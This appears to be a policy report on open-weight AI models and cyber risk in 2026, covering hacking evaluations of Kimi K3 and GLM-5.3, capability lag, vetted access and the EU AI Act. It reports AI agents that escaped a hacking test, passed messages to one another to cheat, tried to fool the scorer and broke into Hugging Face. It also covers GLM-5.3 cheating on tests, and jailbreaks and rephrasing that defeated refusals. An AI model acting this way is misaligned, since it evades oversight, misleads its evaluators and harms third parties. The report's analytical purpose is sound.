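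Incident reports would be more useful if they separated three kinds of access: the developer's own service, another company's service, and a private copy. They should also allow "unknown" as an answer and state how the investigator identified the model. Otherwise, PROMPTSTEAL would count as evidence about self-hosting. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where the attacker was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test, could also be grouped with a criminal's use of ChatGPT.

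Comparing independent sources could also provide the missing discovery rates. If police found conversations with a closed model on devices seized from 50 criminals, and the developer had already flagged 20 of those users, its discovery rate would be about 40 per cent, assuming the 50 were typical of its malicious users. Private copies have no developer's list, so investigators would need two other independent sources, such as seized devices and victims' reports.

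## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026

The record of past attacks is a poor guide to a newly released model, so governments and companies also test new models directly. In the summer of 2026 they tested two open-weight models from Beijing, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Each company published its model's weights eleven days after launch. Z.ai said it waited for safety reasons, while Moonshot was following a schedule.

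### Kimi K3 and the government tests

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anyone preparing for the release of the weights therefore had four days to use the results.

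One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the tasks. Early milestones include crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

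The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.5% and 78.0% (Z.ai's figures) |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
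| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models but much closer to those just below them. CAISI's July assessment gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 38 per cent on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41 per cent. The step counts also need careful reading because, as TechInformed notes, the later steps are longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

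AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, there was no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had included a route to the end.

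For the comparison, the evaluators switched off the American models' filters and other outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. A criminal must therefore choose between a stronger model that may refuse him or get his account closed and a weaker one that will try what he asks. For his purposes, the gap is probably smaller than 32 against 76.

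Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the evaluators ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

Two governments published an independent measurement of Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which nobody had done for gpt-oss, but neither had authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, and the release went ahead. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but exempts internal use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and its size probably limits the number of deployers more than the licence does.

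### What Z.ai did with eleven days

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

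GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on Kimi K3. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm that they are real, it scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

All of this improvement came from further training of the base model Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its score for exploiting them to more than double.

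CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in early July, and by mid-August a model built on the same base scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but a well-funded group that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had nearly the same starting point. Testing only the published version therefore misses part of the risk, as OpenAI recognised with gpt-oss.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Only the refusal training is built into the downloadable model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or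 used the model after release.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* indicates that the company had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. By 2 September people had downloaded the smaller version 441,348 times and the main one 94,403 times.

In eleven days, a developer can test a model against known tricks for getting round its refusals and train it to resist the ones that work. Partners can also scan some important programs and report what they find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are critical or high in severity. It did not say how many were found during the eleven days.

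Fixing the flaws takes longer, because somebody has to confirm each one, then write and test a patch, which thousands of organisations then have to install. The outside review of gpt-oss was similarly rushed, even though it did not involve repairing other people's software.

A delay can also give the developer time to change its mind about releasing the weights. We have little evidence that Z.ai was prepared to do so. It announced a release date before testing was finished, released the weights before that date, and did not say what result would have made it keep them private. The model card gives detailed benchmark scores but no findings from the safety review. OpenAI at least had a threshold for gpt-oss, although it would not show outsiders the details.

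Z.ai's licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. Businesses that sell access to models and have revenues above $10 billion a year must pass a security review that Z.ai designs. The review therefore covers the deployers that regulators and journalists can already see most easily, and exempts small companies, including those with weak safety norms.

### What the tests after release found

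On 17 August, before the main weights were out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. OpenAI sells a competing product, and weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Neither fact makes the prediction wrong, but OpenAI was poorly placed to lecture others about controlling AI.

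Anthropic, another competitor, published its tests on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

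The 12 per cent is consistent with Z.ai's 54.4 per cent, because Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress and Anthropic counted only finished attacks. In a second test, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. Anthropic read this as evidence that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, though these rates represent only a few successes.

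One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is better evidence of what an expert could do with the model than of what a novice could, because the researcher knew where to direct it and how to recognise a promising result.

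Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks usually beat the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's tests, while the same tricks never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether would cost about $1,200, according to Vonk. Whatever the partners tested in August, the model's refusals could not withstand well-known attacks a month later.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security company Irregular reported that the model had succeeded at multistage attacks. In separate tests it had broken its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that ignores instructions is a danger to careful deployers as well as a tool for malicious ones. Open weights make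 outside checking easier, but most of these results came after the release, when it was too late to hold the model back.

### Openness or particular companies

GLM-5.2 came out in June without staged access, and two organisations examined its safeguards with apparently different results. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

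The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 hacking requests clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a crime, the model never refused. Tech Against Terrorism found something similar when it compared openly harmful requests with the same requests from supposed researchers. GLM-5.2's refusals would therefore stop only attackers who reveal their harmful purpose.

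In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Against attacks CAISI developed specially, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

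These results are a reason not to treat open-weight developers as a single group. Z.ai did better than its Chinese competitors on two measures. Falcon3, which had strong refusals, and gpt-oss, which was tested unusually thoroughly, were also open-weight models. Z.ai's own conduct also changed within two months. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and reported no results on its safeguards, but in August it delayed its next open-weight model for safety testing.

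Closed developers vary as well. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He was not especially skilled, and he revealed his full name by editing his CV on the server he was attacking from. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rephrasing the request.

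Openness does not automatically lead to weak safety norms, but it gives a developer less reason to invest in safeguards. A company that spends months training a model to refuse harmful requests knows that somebody can remove those refusals within days, and it will never receive the logs it would need to check whether they worked. The commercial pressure is also strong. In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said publicly that the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, Axios reported.

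These causes are hard to separate with so few companies. Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are trying to catch up with American rivals, so nationality, competitive position and openness overlap. Falcon3 and gpt-oss are useful exceptions, but neither was as capable as GLM-5.3 when it came out. We do not yet have an example of a leading developer publishing the weights of a model that capable after the kind of testing OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

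Open and closed models differ more clearly in the consequences of weak safety norms than in the norms themselves. xAI and Google can still fix the problems Far.ai found, but if Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's refusals, the people Anthropic was worried about would still have the August version.

### How to measure the lag

Capability lag determines how long the rest of the world has to prepare before an open-weight model matches a closed one. In principle, an evaluator can measure it by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two release dates.

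AISI did this in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could manage to others that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI trusted this second result less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In earlier internal tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

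| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Several, from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

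The general figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection by the AI research group Epoch AI, and from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The October figure for hacking comes from Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, and one strong or weak release can move the figure by a couple of months, so the apparent fall in the hacking lag until July and its rise afterward may not be real. The safest reading is that open-weight models were roughly half a year behind in hacking throughout 2026, and somewhat less in general ability.

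A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. Suppose closed models improve by one point a month, then jump ten points in April. An open model that stays six months behind will trail by six points in March and 15 in April, although the lag hasn't changed. The open model will make the same jump in October.

CAISI reports the gap in ability as well as in time. It combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has a 91 per cent chance.

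Something like the April jump did happen in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large gains. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures when open models would match them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed a fourth, harder network. AISI concluded that open models' lag had stayed broadly the same while their hacking ability had risen.

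The evaluator's choice of dates can matter as much as the tests. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the model's lag behind Mythos 5 is about four months measured to the launch and about five measured to the release of the weights. Only the November date matters for private copies. The starting date is also debatable, since Anthropic had Mythos Preview before it told anyone and then gave it only to selected organisations. A hospital outside that group could not use the model to defend itself before GLM-5.3 arrived.

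AISI's figures probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, as an attacker with one target and plenty of time might. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so succeeding against them was easier than it would be against a well-run company.

Low prices shorten the effective lag, because an attacker can compensate for a weaker model by running it more often. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts help when they are independent and failures go unnoticed, as in a search for flaws in a downloaded program. They help much less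 if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, as GLM-5.2 often did at around step 11.

### Using the interval to strengthen defences

If open-weight models reliably catch up with the best closed models after about half a year, governments can plan for it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the closed models can act before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. Using the lag this way is part of a broader policy called societal resilience, which helps institutions withstand and recover from AI misuse instead of relying on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

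Uren thinks governments should plan for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a computer under their desk, and he calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems. He cites the hacker in Addis Ababa, who did not need a frontier model and was hardly slowed down by the guardrails. Uren thinks a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work.

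This is a strong argument for better defences, and security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made a similar call in June. It is a weaker argument against restricting models, because each month that a capable model stays closed gives defenders another month to make repairs. For example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software between April and September, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day.

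Open-weight models help defenders too. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Small security teams can use these models without requesting access, even if no closed developer would include them in a restricted programme.

In late October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including some affecting GitLab, became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says the people responding were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

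Lambert may be right that having many disclosed flaws is healthier than having many undisclosed ones. But the responders' workload shows that finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck. If AI keeps increasing the number of known vulnerabilities while the number of people who can fix them stays about the same, a six-month head start will be enough to fix a smaller share of them each year. It is also unclear how much open-weight models contributed to the surge in disclosures, since closed models find flaws too.

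Patching can even help attackers for a while. Firefox is open source, so its developers may publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people still running the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but at that price many more people can afford it.

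Browser makers could respond by publishing the fix and the update closer together, but many other organisations have no comparable option. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had said that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. In reply, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Delangue's point holds for software that updates automatically, such as a browser or a phone. But a hospital may have to keep an old scanner running for years without updates from its manufacturer, and knowing about the flaw six months early does not help much in that case.

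Some harms, such as fake nudes, cannot be patched. In biology, preparation means stockpiles, laboratories, vaccines and checks on DNA orders, most of which take more than six months to put in place. The lag for biology may also differ from the lag for hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about one field from tests in another. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. Knowing that before the next open-weight release would be more useful than another ExploitBench score.

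## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Preparing during the capability lag only works if closed developers keep their strongest models under control. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when its AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The platform's security team investigated with an open-weight model because commercial models had blocked the work. The incident is the best example supporters of open release have, although parts of it support their opponents' case.

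### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a research prototype it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone.

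Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents did this, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

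In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get test solutions stored on Hugging Face. METR's investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check.

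The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity by agents in the test; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
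| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about agents on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
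| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the companies connect the two cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

### What OpenAI's failure shows

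OpenAI's acknowledgement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only in a narrow sense. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it, and the alert concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had the means of oversight that closed developers are supposed to have. It kept logs, its monitoring raised two alerts before the break-in, and its staff could have stopped the test at any time. In May, an internal team had seen an agent getting onto the internet without permission. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company noticed a problem but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

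An outsider, Hugging Face, made the failure public. OpenAI might have worked out what had happened without Hugging Face's announcement, since it found the stolen credentials itself, but by then it could no longer choose whether the public heard about the intrusion. Hugging Face also gave details sooner. In late July it published a report of 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's full account followed about a month later.

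Hugging Face had its own logs, as the victim of any break-in might, and did not need the weights of OpenAI's models to do any of this. The case therefore shows the value of independent outsiders more clearly than the value of open weights.

Events after 20 July also show an advantage of closed models. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the prototype and encrypted its weights. Even inside one company, staff were still finding and shutting down a related version on 29 July. But nobody could have done the same for a model that thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI's records also established who was responsible. If the agents had been running on a private copy of an open-weight model and its owner had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know.

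OpenAI's models were dangerous in the test partly because they ran without the usual safeguards, and anyone can run an open-weight model that way. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Many people who run an open-weight model will not add anything comparable. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people expected worse attacks once open models reached the same level.

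OpenAI had a security team and a purpose-built test environment. If it could not contain these agents, a hundred less careful deployers running an equally capable open-weight model would probably do worse. The intrusion is a good reason to distrust closed developers, but it also supports the argument that more deployers mean more failures.

### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face first detected the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort its security alerts. The team then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of the attackers' code and commands. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

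The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. Running the model locally also meant the team didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another firm during the break-in, as it would have with a commercial model.

Accounts differ slightly on which models were involved. According to 鲍, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in the *Financial Times* in September that the failed tool was built on Anthropic's Claude Code and that its replacement was a model Nvidia had derived from GLM-5.2. The July disclosure names GLM-5.2 itself as the replacement. In both accounts, the team used an open-weight model under its own control.

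A filter that looks only at text can't easily avoid this kind of refusal, because an investigator who pastes in malicious code and asks what it does sends much the same request as a criminal who wants to improve it. A provider can treat the two differently only after someone has checked their identities.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models. The company's disclosure was more restrained and said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Opponents of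 restrictions in Washington soon took up the story.

Delangue and Willison are right that safeguards hindered a defender. But one successful investigation cannot show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 did not refuse Hugging Face's analysts, and it might not refuse a thief either. To compare the two effects, we would need to know how many attacks open models make possible and how many investigations they speed up, and the record of known attacks is too incomplete for that.

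Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to run a large model at short notice, because running models is its business. In the comments on the disclosure, a reader asked whether companies without Hugging Face's servers could do something similar with a smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop machines. Many firms could afford that, but they would still need someone who knows how to set it up.

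### Whether vetted access would have worked

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber earlier in 2026. In April it added tiers with fewer restrictions after some security partners complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It also relaxed the filters on GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders doing several kinds of work, including malware analysis. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, was therefore not quite right to say in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers legitimate investigators a verified way round the filters.

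Hugging Face joined the programme only after the intrusion. If it had enrolled in the spring, OpenAI's model might well have done the analysis. METR's investigation is some evidence for this, because a closed model handled material from the same incident once its developer allowed it to. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records and ran into the same kind of filter. OpenAI switched the filter off for them, which METR called "crucial for our work".

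Enrolling after an attack has begun is much less useful. *SEC536*, a course from the security training organisation SANS, advises companies to test an open-weight model in advance: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." That is sound advice for a company that has the hardware. A company without it could apply for vetted access in advance, and doing both is probably sensible for a large company.

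Closed providers have made vetted access easier since July. On 21 August Anthropic announced that its Mythos 5 model would scan customers' code for flaws, and that security companies would build it into their own products. Customers of these products get a finished result, such as a suggested repair, but cannot instruct the model themselves. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company also promised vetted defenders fewer blocks and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. It did not mention the Hugging Face intrusion, and it had been working on wider access since the spring.

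The promised changes arrived in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, and the lowest covers both incident response and the analysis of malicious software. Individuals can apply for it as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This would cover most of what Hugging Face needed in July, with some important exceptions:

- Two days is a long time during a break-in, and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours.
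- Anthropic normally keeps data from users in the programme so that it can watch for misuse, so stolen credentials would leave the victim's systems. It plans to let some organisations store this data in cloud systems they control.
- Approved users may still run into some refusals, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion.
- A security firm that works for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. Many victims of a break-in rely on such firms.

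For general users, by contrast, OpenAI tightened the safeguards on its most advanced models in August, citing the growing risks from their hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). This makes early vetting more important, because defenders who have not enrolled are likely to meet more refusals than before.

### Whether outside critics need the weights

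Several safety findings of 2025 and 2026 depended on access to weights and could not have been made by sending questions to a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues used weights to show that innocent fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, Sokhansanj used them to compare modified models with unmodified ones, and TamperBench used them to test defences against tampering.

These results are useful, but they mostly concern a danger that open release creates. If developers kept all their weights private, far fewer people would need to know how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, so it would be odd to count this research as a large benefit of publishing weights. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their own fairly small models, so their work did not require any company to release a leading one.

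Studying the internals of a capable model is a stronger reason for critics to want weights. AISI, a government body, regularly tests leading closed models, but its Model Transparency team still needs weights for some of its work. A university group without AISI's standing will rely on weights more.

Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people misuse it. Arditi's research on refusals, for example, helped others to remove them.

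A closed developer can instead give outside investigators access to its records and staff, as OpenAI did for METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing. This kind of access is better than downloadable weights for finding out what went wrong in a particular incident, because the weights alone would not have given the investigators the record of what the agents did in July.

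But OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which didn't cover how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the warnings. No independent investigator has therefore published an explanation of why OpenAI let the tests continue after the first alert, which is the most important question for oversight. The main source on that is OpenAI's report, which it prepared with advisers it had hired.

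OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it knew a company might not invite investigators back after a damaging report, and that this influenced some of its decisions. METR did not take payment, but it still needed OpenAI's goodwill, as it had when it reviewed gpt-oss.

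The investigators could not query the prototype that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. With the prototype's weights, other researchers could have rerun the experiment and checked the conclusions. But the prototype had just broken into a company, which is a strong reason not to publish its weights.

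Vetted access could replace open weights for some of this work if developers let approved researchers fine-tune models and study their internals on the developers' own servers, kept old versions available, and gave up their veto over what the researchers publish. Somebody other than the developer would have to choose the researchers, or the most persistent critics might never get in. Even researchers with good credentials can struggle to get access now. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study what models can do in an attack find it much harder to get.

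A vetting scheme will also miss people whom nobody thought to invite. Anyone can download an open-weight model and find a fault in it, including a student without an institution. Much of this work doesn't need the most capable model available, and a developer could publish models as small as those O'Brien and colleagues used with little risk of enabling a serious attack. Small models could not have done what OpenAI's agents did in July, and some failures may appear only in the strongest systems, so research on small models has limits. Still, the needs of outside critics are a much clearer reason to publish the weights of modest models than those of the most capable ones. For the most capable models, vetted access with independent terms would be safer than publishing the weights.

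## The European Union's AI Act and open models

Testing, staged release and access for outside researchers have so far been mostly voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes some precautions compulsory for developers of both open-weight and closed models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of older models, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

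### Who owes what

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, its term for the products that companies build on models. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with its latest amendments marked.

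The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out most of the duties below.

| Who | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | The Commission's AI Office |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | AI Office |
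| Someone who modifies a model | None as a model provider, unless the change is very large | AI Office, if the change is large enough |
| Company that builds a product on another company's model | Duties for the product, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI | Mostly national authorities |
| Business that uses AI | Labelling deepfakes and supporting staff's understanding of AI; more for high-risk uses such as recruitment, from December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
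| Private user | None under the Act, though criminal law still applies | None under the Act |

National authorities therefore supervise most of the businesses that deploy open-weight models, and many of these authorities are not ready. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

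### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models. Those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the architecture and information about the model's use as well as the weights. The licence must also let people use, change and pass on the model without monetisation. The conditions that Z.ai and Moonshot set for some companies selling access to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 probably disqualify both models.

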